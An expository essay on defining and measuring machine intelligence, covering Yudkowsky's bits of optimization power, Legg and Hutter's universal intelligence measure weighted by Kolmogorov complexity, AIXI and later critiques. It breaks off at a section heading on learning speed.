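# Measuring intelligence as efficient optimization across domains

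## What a measure of intelligence has to do

Psychologists measure intelligence by setting people problems and comparing their scores. Several researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have sought a definition that also covers machines, animals and anything else that acts, and many of them define intelligence as success at reaching goals. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), write that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, ends *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Both definitions involve reaching goals in many different settings, but only Yudkowsky's mentions efficiency, and much of the disagreement about measurement is about efficiency.

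Natural selection, a rat, a person and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, rank differently depending on what is measured. By finished products, natural selection comes first, because it has made butterflies and no engineer can. Yet Yudkowsky, in *Optimization* (2008), calls it stupid by human standards, because engineers use vastly less time and material than a global ecosystem does and are catching up fast. By chess, Deep Blue beats nearly everyone. But if the rules change, Legg and Hutter point out, Kasparov is still a formidable player, while Deep Blue is useless until somebody reworks it. A rat can't play chess, but it can learn its way around new places, which Deep Blue cannot do. Legg and Hutter also imagine a rat with a person's ability to learn and solve problems. They think nobody would call that rat more intelligent than a person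 just because its brain is smaller. So the resources used seem to matter a great deal when comparing evolution with engineers, but not at all when comparing the clever rat with the person, and a measure of intelligence has to specify how much they count.

### Why not use the tests we have

Legg and Hutter accept IQ tests for people because the scores are stable over time and predict academic performance. But every version of these tests has scored a person relative to other people. Alfred Binet's 1905 test had 30 short everyday tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits, and Binet compared each child's raw score with those of other children of the same age. IQ itself began as a ratio, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern testers fit the scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100. Machines have no comparable reference population, since some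 would outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the whole distribution would shift with every advance in technology.

An IQ test also samples a few skills and relies on their correlation with others. That correlation mostly holds in people, but it need not hold in machines. Legg and Hutter observe in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that a programmer could combine separate routines for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies into a program that gets a respectable score but is good for almost nothing else.

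Nobody writes such routines for a modern language model, but the same worry applies to its training data. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues that the data are now so large that it is very hard to tell how much they overlap with the tests, so a model trained on more text may score higher without being more intelligent. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) adds a human comparison, citing the College Board's figure that 20 hours of practice raise a score on the SAT, the American college entrance test, by 115 points. It concludes that human tests have no validity for machines. That seems too strong, because a score is hard to interpret when the overlap is unknown but still carries some information. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues more carefully that psychologists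 validated these tests on humans, and that the tests may not be valid outside that population.

Yudkowsky makes a simpler objection in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), asking the reader to imagine the Wright brothers designing their aeroplane around a "Fly-Q" test that was standardized on the average pigeon and gave marks for wingspan.

The other famous candidate is the Turing test, in which human judges hold a typed conversation and try to tell a computer from a person. Legg and Hutter report the common criticism that this tests humanness. To pass, a machine must hide its speed at arithmetic and fake typing errors, and at least one person has failed because a judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. The philosopher Ned Block also described a machine that hardly seems intelligent but would pass by looking up every reply in a gigantic table of stored answers.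 Legg and Hutter admit that Block's argument applies equally to any test of outward behaviour, including their own, but they do not care how a system works if it really succeeds across a huge range of problems. The Turing test also cannot rank a rat against Deep Blue, since both fail it.

### Agents, rewards, preferences and programs

To get away from human tests, Legg and Hutter borrow a set-up from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The *agent* is the system under test. The *environment* is whatever it deals with. The agent sends actions, and the environment returns observations together with a number, the *reward*, which indicates how good the agent's current situation is. The reward stands in for instructions: a tester cannot explain a task to a dog, or to an arbitrary program, but can hand out treats. (The price is that the agent has to work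 out what the task is as well as solve it, and a low score doesn't reveal which part went wrong.)

Their example is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up, and wins the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, and the coins, the tossing and the payout are the environment. If the game lasts 100 rounds and each correct guess pays 0.01, nobody can collect more than 1. The *value* of an agent in an environment, written V, is the total reward it can expect to collect there. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so an agent that always guesses 1 has a value of 0.5, and one that guesses at random has a value of about 0.33. If the coins are biased and land heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81% of rounds. The value of always guessing 1 drops to 0.18, while an agent that keeps count and switches its guess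 gets most of the way to 0.81. These two agents would have similar values with fair coins, which is a good reason to test in more than one environment.

The cap on total reward also settles how to weigh early reward against later reward. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every round. The first agent leads 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails 900 to 936 after 1,000. Which agent is better depends on how much early success should count, and there is no neutral answer. Legg and Hutter therefore admit only environments that give a total reward of at most 1, so that each environment's reward schedule determines how much early success counts.

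Natural selection receives no reward signal, and a stranger's goals have no visible score, so Yudkowsky starts from a *preference ordering*, a ranking of possible outcomes from worse to better by the system's own standards. His example in *Optimization* is a Toyota Corolla. Very few arrangements of its roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms make a vehicle. Rearranging the parts of the air conditioner nearly always produces a car that its human user ranks lower, while a few faster or safer designs rank higher. The ordering shows which outcomes are better than others, but not by how much. An observer can often infer it from behaviour. For example, someone playing against Deep Blue can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Sometimes no ordering exists. If gene variant A displaces B, B displaces C and C displaces A, then on Yudkowsky's view evolution isn't optimizing anything during that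 cycle.

A test that uses many environments needs a way to compare them, and Legg and Hutter use the length of their descriptions. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because a program that produces it would have to be about as long as the record itself. An environment is also a kind of program, so it has a K, which determines how much it counts in the Legg–Hutter score (universal intelligence).

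The *reference machine* is the universal computer that runs the programs being measured. Switching to another universal computer increases K by at most the length of a program that lets the new machine imitate the old one. That length is fixed, and for reasonable machines it is small. But one could design a contrived machine with a particular record of coin flips built in as a single instruction, and on that machine the record would be simple. No general procedure can compute K, so practical tests need a substitute such as Levin complexity, which counts running time as well as program length.

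That leaves *resources*. A reader's comment under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* defines a resource as something that can serve more than one goal, where using it for one makes it unavailable for another. Computing time, energy and money all qualify, and so do attempts when their number is limited. A thief who tries all 10,000 codes on a four-digit lock will open it, as will a thief who correctly guesses that the code is the owner's year of birth. If the score ignores the number of attempts, both thieves get the same score. Another reader's comment, under *Optimization*, objects that if a measure leaves out time, trials and resources, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search.

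### Seventy definitions, two families

Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) gathers some 70 informal definitions: 18 from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Many are lists of abilities, such as "The capacity to learn, reason, and understand." Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* dismisses the dictionary and psychology definitions as "black boxes containing human parts". That is a little unfair to the psychologists, since one of them, Dean Simonton, speaks of capacities that let an individual "adapt and thrive in any given environment", which is close to what the AI researchers want. Legg and Hutter argue that reasoning, planning and learning matter because they help an agent succeed, so a definition in terms of success already covers them, along with any useful abilities that humans lack.

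Most definitions based on success include no other criterion. The computer scientist David Fogel considers a system intelligent if its adaptive behaviour serves "to meet goals in a range of environments". Hassan Masum and colleagues define intelligence as "doing well at a broad range of tasks", and Ben Goertzel defines it as "Achieving complex goals in complex environments". Legg and Hutter's own definition is of the same kind.

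A smaller group of definitions also takes limited resources into account. For the inventor Ray Kurzweil, intelligence is the ability "to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals". Pei Wang requires a system to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources". David Poole and colleagues ask for appropriate choices "given perceptual limitations and finite computation", and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, ask for suitable behaviour "within some limits of speed and complexity". The definition by Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum is a borderline case. It requires a system "to rapidly find an adequate solution" in an immense search space, so the only resource it considers is time. Yudkowsky belongs in this group because he proposes dividing by the resources used. Legg and Hutter consider the added condition either superfluous or wrong,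 although they agree that efficiency is worth pursuing for its own sake.

### How to judge a measure

Legg and Hutter judge tests and definitions by twelve properties, several of which they carry over from human testing. A measure should be valid, meaning that it measures intelligence rather than a related quantity, and informative, meaning that it gives an absolute number (or perhaps several) for comparing many agents. It should have a wide range, from very low intelligence to superhuman, and be general enough to apply to both a fly and a learning algorithm. It should also be dynamic, meaning that it takes learning into account. Most IQ tests measure what a person can do now, so a low score can reflect a lack of schooling rather than a lack of ability to learn. They also want a measure to be unbiased between cultures and species, universal rather than centred on humans, fundamental enough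 to survive changes in technology, formal, objective, fully defined and practical.

Yudkowsky's list in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* overlaps with this one. He too wants a quantity that isn't specific to humans. He also wants to separate function from form, and complains that the Turing test is like certifying that anything indistinguishable from a bird can fly, which doesn't help anyone build an aeroplane. As a sanity check, he says the measure should give a very high score to something that could build a Dyson sphere (a structure enclosing a star to collect its energy), but not to something that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to.

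Yudkowsky's remaining criteria are harder to satisfy together. The measure should allow comparisons between systems with different goals. Average utility doesn't, because adding 3 to all of a system's utilities or multiplying them by 5 leaves its preferences unchanged, so the raw numbers can't be compared across systems. The measure should also let an observer recognize intelligence without assuming the goal in advance, and it should respect creative shortcuts, such as taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand, which is not illegal in real life. Yudkowsky would also like an operational test, but he concedes that this conflicts strongly with comparing different goals and respecting shortcuts, and he gives it up. A fair chess tournament, for example, needs fixed rules and the same aim for every player, so it would disqualify a player who removed the queen by hand and give a low score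 to one who wanted something other than winning.

Legg and Hutter make the same sacrifice, since nobody can compute K, and they defend it with an analogy. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind, although nobody can check for every kind. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, anyone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that it is better to keep the strong definition and improve the tests. This is a fair defence of an uncomputable definition, but it doesn't address two other problems. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking of two agents can change with the reference machine, which is hard to reconcile with calling the measure "objective" and "unbiased". The reward also supplies the goal from outside, so an agent with no interest in the reward scores badly however capable it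 is. Yudkowsky's demand for observation without presumption was supposed to prevent this.

Anyone who builds such a measure first has to decide how to score a single task, then which environments to include and how much weight to give each. They also need a way to grade difficulty and to distinguish an agent that is equally good across tasks from one that excels at only a few. They have to decide whether the score should account for resources and, if so, whether to count only compute, energy and money or also experience and built-in knowledge. Finally, they have to estimate the total from a finite sample of tasks and decide whether the result represents what the system could do or only what it did during testing.

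## Scoring a single task in bits of optimization

Yudkowsky scores a task by how rare a result at least as good would be if nothing were steering towards it. The calculation in *Measuring Optimization Power* starts from the preference ordering of the system under study. The next step is to count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system reached, and to divide that count by the number of all possible outcomes. The negative base-2 logarithm of this fraction is the *optimization power*, in bits:

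optimization power = −log<sub>2</sub>(outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

A panel of ten on-off switches has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 settings. If an agent ranks them from best to worst without ties and leaves the panel in its favourite setting, it scores 10 bits, because only one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good. The second-best setting scores 9 bits (2 in 1,024), the fourth-best scores 8, the 512th scores 1, and the worst scores 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst. Ties at the top lower the score. If two of the switches do nothing and the agent doesn't care about them, four settings share first place, and reaching any of them scores 8 bits.

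The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky notes that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. A one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits, according to the *Optimization* page of the forum LessWrong, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026. The logarithm also lets us add the scores from separate tasks. Two of the switch panels have 1,048,576 combined settings, so getting the best setting on both scores 20 bits.

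### Why bits and not utility

Counting uses only the order of the outcomes, so the arbitrary scale of utility numbers doesn't affect the result. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky gives a second reason for counting. The amount of optimization needed to find a solution depends on how rare solutions that good are, so a solution worth 80 units didn't necessarily take twice as much optimization as one worth 40. If 80-unit solutions are common, finding one isn't impressive.

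The drawback is that the score doesn't depend on the stakes. In a remark about entropy, Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that determines whether the world survives. Setting it correctly scores 1 bit, because there are two possible outcomes. Finding the best setting of the ten-switch panel scores 10 bits, even if the panel only controls the lights in a garden shed. This is acceptable in a measure of how precisely a system steers, but bits can't be used to measure how much good or harm the system did.

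The measure also needs a utility function when outcomes are uncertain, because a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine whether a safe plan beats a gamble. The 2008 post *Optimization* proposes inferring a utility function and counting the possible plans with expected utility equal to or greater than that of the agent's plan. The result depends on whose probabilities are used. An observer who knows less than the agent will underrate its plans, and the main sign of this is that the agent keeps doing better than the observer expected.

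### What to choose before counting

Counting outcomes requires first choosing which outcomes are possible. Yudkowsky's Toyota Corolla is far rarer among all arrangements of its atoms than among the running vehicles that could be made from them. If only the parts of the air conditioner can move, the space is smaller still. The number of bits differs in all three cases, although the car and the driver's preferences are the same.

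Most real outcomes are also continuous, as one reader pointed out in a comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, so we can't count them. Instead, we need a *measure*, a rule that gives every set of outcomes a size. Suppose a player aims a dart at the centre of a board with a radius of 32 centimetres and lands it 1 centimetre away. By area, 1/1,024 of the board is at least as close to the centre, so the throw scores 10 bits. Under a measure that makes all distances from the centre equally likely, the fraction is 1/32 and the same throw scores 5 bits.

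Yudkowsky answers that the measure should describe how likely the outcomes are without any optimization. That works for the dartboard if a blindfolded player hits every part of it equally often. It is less helpful for the car, because shaking up atoms and nailing randomly sawn boards together are both unoptimized processes, but they have very different odds of producing a vehicle. People also tend to use their own baseline without noticing. They hardly count a solution as an achievement if it seems obvious to them, even though a chimpanzee or a snail might never find it. Yudkowsky thinks this is one reason people say that AI has made no progress, because they measure from what they find obvious and many programs don't even get that far.

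The choice of preferences also needs a constraint, because an observer who invents them afterwards can give any outcome a top score. Thirty coin flips score 30 bits if the observer claims the goal was the exact sequence that came up. Yudkowsky's test is whether describing the goal shortens the description of what happens next. Stating a 30-flip sequence as a goal takes as much space as recording it, so the supposed goal explains nothing. "Deep Blue wants to win", however, is short and predicts the results of many games.

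He also says that highly optimized events are strong evidence of an optimizer. A reader objected that this resembles a fallacy about statistical significance. If any optimizer that might be present would exert at least 100 bits of optimization, then a 10-bit result is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. The objection seems right, because the bits give only the odds under chance, and to judge whether an optimizer was at work we also need to know what an optimizer would have done.

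### From optimization to intelligence

In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth and power, which also help people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he doesn't equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain. He defines it as optimization that is both efficient and cross-domain.

One is success in more than one domain. Yudkowsky's standard examples are the bee and the beaver. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, both very improbable structures, but the bee can't work out how to build a dam, and the beaver can't work out how to build a hive. A person can learn to build both and can also combine them. The reference article *general intelligence* describes a human who looks at the two animals and imagines a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. *Is “general intelligence”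 a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that generality isn't all-or-nothing.

The other condition is economy, and the 2008 *Optimization* post offers two versions of it. The first divides optimization power by the resources used. Yudkowsky had heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, and it reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint that managers count lines of code as produced when they should count them as spent. Memory and processing power likewise belong on the cost side. (After Hanson objected to the division, Yudkowsky conceded that it was "handwaving".)

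The second version measures how much *prior* optimization it took to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. This matters for the bee, whose hive-building comes mostly from natural selection, and for Deep Blue, which has to optimize every game separately, whereas its programmers did their work once. Prior work is hard to trace. Yudkowsky says that building a nuclear power plant requires an economy and a history of science, which is partly why he speaks of optimization *processes* rather than optimizers. A reader asked whether building a wagon in 1850 takes better or more optimization than building a car in 1950. Answering with the formula requires first deciding how much of the surrounding society to include.

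### Ten million easy bits

The best-known difficulty for the bit count came from a reader called Toby, in the comments under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. He described two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two consecutive bits may differ. Only two of the 2<sup>10,000,000</sup> possible strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so a success scores 9,999,999 bits. (Yudkowsky's reply calls this the "alternating-bits" problem, which would give the same score because there are also exactly two strictly alternating strings.) In the second task, the bits must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Far more strings qualify, so a success scores fewer bits, even though this task is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve almost instantly.

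Yudkowsky accepted the arithmetic but disputed what it shows. He replied that the first task looks easy because a person immediately thinks of a short program that solves it, with no noticeable effort. A mind that couldn't see the pattern might struggle with every bit, and some other mind might sing MP3s very easily. If the solver could only submit random strings to a tester it couldn't look inside, the first task would be the harder one. He therefore separated optimization from *impressiveness*, which depends on how a particular kind of mind searches. He made a similar point about draughts (checkers). Researchers had recently written a program that provably plays it correctly, and he considered it absurd to conclude that playing draughts needs no optimization just because a mechanical solution is known.

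One reply in the thread was that the difficulty depends largely on the tester. If it only answers "good" or "bad", the task does get harder as the number of acceptable strings falls. But if it gives a grade, such as the number of neighbouring pairs that match, the solver can work along the string one place at a time, flipping every bit from that position onwards and keeping the change only if the grade rises. After 9,999,999 such tests all the bits are the same, while blind guessing would take about 2<sup>9,999,999</sup> tries on average. The score is the same in both cases because two strings out of 2<sup>10,000,000</sup> are perfect, and the bit count depends on the size of the target, not on whether nearby strings help the solver find it.

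Yudkowsky's remedy is to consider how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches the space. We can apply this to Toby's tasks by counting programs instead of outputs. A program of n bits gets a weight of 2^-n, the probability of producing it with n coin tosses. A program that prints ten million identical bits might be 200 bits long, so finding one scores at most about 200 bits. A program that prints a pleasant song has to contain or generate a melody and turn it into a valid MP3 file, which surely takes many more bits. The song therefore scores higher, as Toby thought it should.

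The reply works for this pair of tasks, but only by replacing one measure with another, and the earlier problem of choice returns because a program's length depends on the reference machine. Changing to another reasonable machine is unlikely to reverse a comparison between 200 bits and many thousands, but it could reverse a closer one. Yudkowsky writes that there is "no absolute easiness" apart from random selection. Natural selection moves along a smooth slope in small local steps, while a person uses calculus to jump ahead, and he sees no fact about which of them shows how easy the slope inherently is.

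A more troublesome example of Toby's is a large travelling-salesman problem with only two acceptable bit strings, where the task is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. If the strings are the same length as in the trivial task, the original score is the same too. Scoring programs instead of strings doesn't separate the two tasks very well either, because a program that reads the list, tries every route and keeps the shortest is also only a few lines long. With just 30 cities, it would have to check about 4 × 10<sup>30</sup> routes. A short program can therefore take impractically long to run, so any measure of difficulty as the effort of finding a solution has to include running time as well as program length.

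The bit count is a consistent way to state how rare an outcome is, given an outcome space, a measure and a preference ordering. It doesn't show how much work the solver did, so it is narrower than the word "power" suggests. The reply to Toby is effectively a concession on this point, because it treats the solver's work as a question about the space of programs.

Yudkowsky added that talk of optimization is more natural when a system succeeds at several problems, since with a single problem "This is the goal" may be no more informative than "This is the output". Toby then asked for an example that would yield intelligence and not just optimization power, and pointed out that the set of problems can't include every possible problem. The no-free-lunch theorems show that, averaged over all possible problems, no search method does better than any other. Some problems therefore have to count for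 more than others, and the bits scored on a single task don't determine how to weight them.

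## Adding up performance across all environments

The no-free-lunch theorems give every possible problem the same weight. Legg and Hutter avoid the theorems' conclusion by giving simpler environments more weight. Their score, *universal intelligence*, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the weighted sum of an agent's values in all computable environments.

### Rewards without a horizon

The agent and the environment take turns, and each exchange is one cycle. The agent picks its action from a fixed list, such as left, right, up and down. Each reward is a number between 0 and 1. A simple environment might send the observation "cold" with a reward of 0, "warm" with 1 and "hot" with 0.3. Formally, the agent is a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent arrives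 at those probabilities, so a person pressing buttons is an agent too.

The exchange can go on forever, so the total reward could be infinite. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually prevent this by *discounting*: they multiply a reward by a factor γ (gamma), slightly below 1, for every cycle the agent must wait for it. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten cycles away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred cycles away. An agent that maximizes this discounted total has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead (1 ÷ (1 − γ)). Legg and Hutter object that, whatever the planning horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses, for example, but not for chess. They also want a single intelligence score, and each choice of γ would produce a different one.

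Legg and Hutter consider discounting rewards by dividing the reward in cycle i by i<sup>2</sup>. An agent would then plan about as far ahead as it has already lived, much as people seem to do. But capping the total reward in any environment at 1 is simpler, because it keeps the sum finite without discounting.

The cap removes γ, but the overall balance between early and late reward still depends on the relative weights of environments that give reward quickly and those that give it slowly.

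Some critics find the cap on rewards unrealistic because the universe has no such limit. Legg and Hutter reply that a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, like the pain of touching something hot, and not something the universe itself provides. A more accurate model would put a separate goal system between the world and the agent, and this system could easily apply the cap. For simplicity, they make the goal system part of the environment. They keep it outside the agent because a perfect agent that contained it could give itself the maximum reward without doing anything.

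### Every computable environment

An environment, like an agent, is a rule that gives probabilities, in this case for the next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter want to include as many environments as possible, so they keep all those whose probabilities a program can compute. They don't include every environment because most have no finite description, so no computer could run them as a test, and most have too little structure for an agent to learn anything.

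The set still includes environments that involve chance. The definition only requires that a program can compute the probability of each outcome. For a fair coin, a very short program can do this, even though no short program can predict a particular series of tosses. The set is infinite, and there is no upper limit on how complex its environments can be.

The real world might not be computable, in which case it would be missing from the set of environments. Legg and Hutter answer that no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense, including those of quantum theory. Even if someone found an exception, a computable approximation of the universe would still be extremely accurate in a huge range of situations, so an agent that did well in computable environments would probably do well in the real world too. This seems to be one of the safer assumptions in the construction, while the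 weights are more contentious.

### Occam's razor and the banknote game

Infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to infinity. To choose unequal weights, Legg and Hutter look at the problem from the agent's side. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and many hypotheses fit what it has seen so far. It needs another principle to choose between them, and the usual one is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

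IQ tests already rely on this rule. The expected answer to "What follows 2, 4, 6, 8?" is 10. But the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58 for k = 1 to 5. The data can't rule out 58, but testers mark it wrong because the formula is needlessly complicated.

However, good reasoning doesn't always succeed. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or No?" If the player says yes, the questioner hands over the note. If the player says no, the questioner keeps it. An intelligent player might try both answers a few times, but by the 13th note will surely say yes. The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive by luck. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the more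 intelligent answer, because intelligence means choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows. A measure of intelligence should therefore reward the use of Occam's razor on average, even though it sometimes fails.

To do this, they give each environment a weight of 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program, so each extra bit halves the weight. The answer to Toby's puzzle about ten million identical bits used the same halving, but applied it to programs that solve a task rather than to the environments that set one.

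These weights favour a player who always says yes over one who refuses only in round 13. Suppose each note is worth 0.05, and compare the deadly game with a harmless one that has the same rules but no gun. Always saying yes earns 1 in the harmless game and 0.6 in the deadly one (the 12 notes before the shot). Refusing only in round 13 earns 0.95 in both. The refusal therefore loses 0.05 in the harmless game and gains 0.35 in the deadly one, so always saying yes is better if the harmless game has more than seven times the weight. Three extra bits in the deadly game's program are enough, since they make a factor of eight, and specifying both a gun and a round number surely takes more than three. The sum counts being shot only as the loss of later rewards, which understates the harm.

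The argument for these weights is weaker than the arithmetic because it moves from what a sensible agent should believe to how a tester should weight the tests. These weights ensure that agents which prefer simple hypotheses do well on average, but they don't show that this preference is intelligent. Similarly, if a tester gave enough weight to games with a gun in round 13, players who refuse the 13th note would score highest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decision-makers in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

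Legg and Hutter point out that a complex environment need not be difficult, since one with a very rich structure might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They weight environments by complexity anyway, because Occam's razor applies to the simplicity of hypotheses about the world, not the simplicity of good strategies.

### The sum

The full definition is

Υ(agent) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(agent, μ)

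where μ (mu) is a computable environment with capped rewards. A toy version with only three environments shows how the sum works. Suppose their complexities are 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist gets everything in the most complex environment and nothing in the other two, while a modest generalist gets half the reward in the simpler two and a tenth in the third.

| K | Weight | Specialist's value | Specialist's contribution | Generalist's value | Generalist's contribution |
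|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 1 | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 0.003125 |
| Total | | | 0.031 | | 0.191 |

The generalist scores about six times as much, although it is mediocre in two environments and poor in the third. An agent that was perfect in all three would score 0.406. The specialist's perfect result adds no more to its total than raising the value in the simplest environment from 0.5 to 0.625 would add to the generalist's. (Real environments would need far more than five bits, but the ratios depend only on the differences between their complexities.)

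With infinitely many environments, the imbalance is more extreme. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine the score almost completely. The figure of 100 is debatable, because the number of environments grows quickly with complexity, which partly offsets their shrinking weights. But all the weights add up to no more than 1, so beyond some level of complexity, the remaining environments together hardly affect the score.

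The formula can also be read as a lottery. Someone draws an environment at random, with a probability equal to its weight, and puts the agent into it without saying which one it is. Υ is the total reward the agent can expect. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, write this as the agent's value in a single environment that is a mixture of all the others. This form also makes it easy to see which agent has the highest Υ.

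### From random actions to AIXI

Legg and Hutter support their definition by checking that it ranks some simple agents sensibly. They place an agent that acts at random at the bottom. It can't exploit even the simplest pattern, though it scores above 0 because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does. Only an agent trying to fail would do worse. But Leike and Hutter (2015) observe in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that getting the lowest possible score takes as much skill as getting the highest, because swapping high rewards for low ones turns an agent that seeks reward into one that avoids it.

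Deep Blue is close to the bottom too. Its value in the chess environment is very high, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward elsewhere.

The next agent is a simple learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. In nine cycles out of ten it takes the action with the best record for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. It plays chess very badly, but it learns basic regularities in a great many environments, so Legg and Hutter rank it above Deep Blue.

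The table learner fails in an environment that rewards the agent only when its action differs from its previous one. The best strategy is to alternate between up and down, but this learner doesn't keep track of its last action. A second version, with a table that covers the last two cycles, can learn to alternate.

Both versions fail in an environment modeled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward in every cycle. Climbing gives none, but in the next cycle the agent slides down and gets 16 times the reward that resting would have given in that cycle. Although rewards halve from one cycle to the next, repeatedly climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward in total as resting. A learner that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from occasional random moves. A third version, which adds up its estimates of the next two rewards,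 climbs.

AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, ranks highest. In each cycle it considers every computable environment, weights each one by 2<sup>−K</sup> and by how well it fits the history so far, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. In terms of the lottery, it plays as well as possible without knowing which environment it has drawn. It may still do badly in a particular environment, such as the banknote game, where it would presumably say yes in round 13 and get shot. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, states the result the same way: AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment, but no agent gets a higher weighted average.

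### Which of these claims have proofs

It can be proved that no agent has a higher Υ than AIXI, and Legg and Hutter call the proof easy. Υ is an agent's expected reward in the combined environment, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximizes this expected reward. The proof requires AIXI and Υ to use the same reference machine.

Legg and Hutter argue for the rest of the ranking but don't prove it. They say that the table learner beats the random agent in almost all environments because almost all have some structure it can use, which is plausible. Their only support for placing Deep Blue above the random agent is their claim that random action is worst. They also reason that the learner with the longer memory can adapt to anything the first learner can, so it must generally do better. But a bigger table takes longer to fill, so in an environment where the short table is enough, the learner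 with the longer one may miss the best rewards while it is still experimenting. Legg and Hutter concede that it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents scores higher. Leike and Hutter showed that a suitably contrived reference machine can bring any computable agent's score close to the maximum, so no proof of the ranking could hold for every reference machine.

Some of AIXI's other theoretical properties have turned out to mean less than they seemed to. The 2006 paper mentions that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that when the set contains all computable environments, this is true of every agent, even unintelligent ones. This is because, for any agent, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes anything else.

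The 2007 paper adds that AIXI's performance converges to the best possible in any environment where a general agent can achieve this. Some environments don't meet this condition. Suppose one environment gives reward forever if the first action is up and never if it is down, while another does the reverse. No agent can be right in both, because it gets only one first action and can't make up for a wrong choice by learning. Leike and Hutter note that the theorem therefore doesn't apply to the full set of computable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also reports that AIXI doesn't eventually act optimally in every computable environment, contrary to an earlier conjecture. With an unlucky choice of weights, AIXI never explores enough to find the better option.

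In 2007 Legg and Hutter wondered whether some general version of the no-free-lunch theorems might limit the scores of computable agents (those that, unlike AIXI, a computer can run). They added that if such a limit existed for feasible machines and people scored above it, people would have to contain something uncomputable. Leike and Hutter later proved that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, although none can equal it. Their version of the measure discounts later rewards and includes slightly more environments. A program can store what AIXI would do in the first thousand or million cycles and then do anything, because the remaining rewards hardly count. So no ceiling below AIXI's score applies to computable agents in general, though one might still apply to machines of a realistic size, since the stored table would be enormous.

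Nobody knows where people would rank. Legg and Hutter expect a person to spot and exploit the structure of extremely simple environments. But much of the human brain is specialized for information from human sense organs, which is nothing like a stream of arbitrary symbols, so they suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

### Learning speed and computing time

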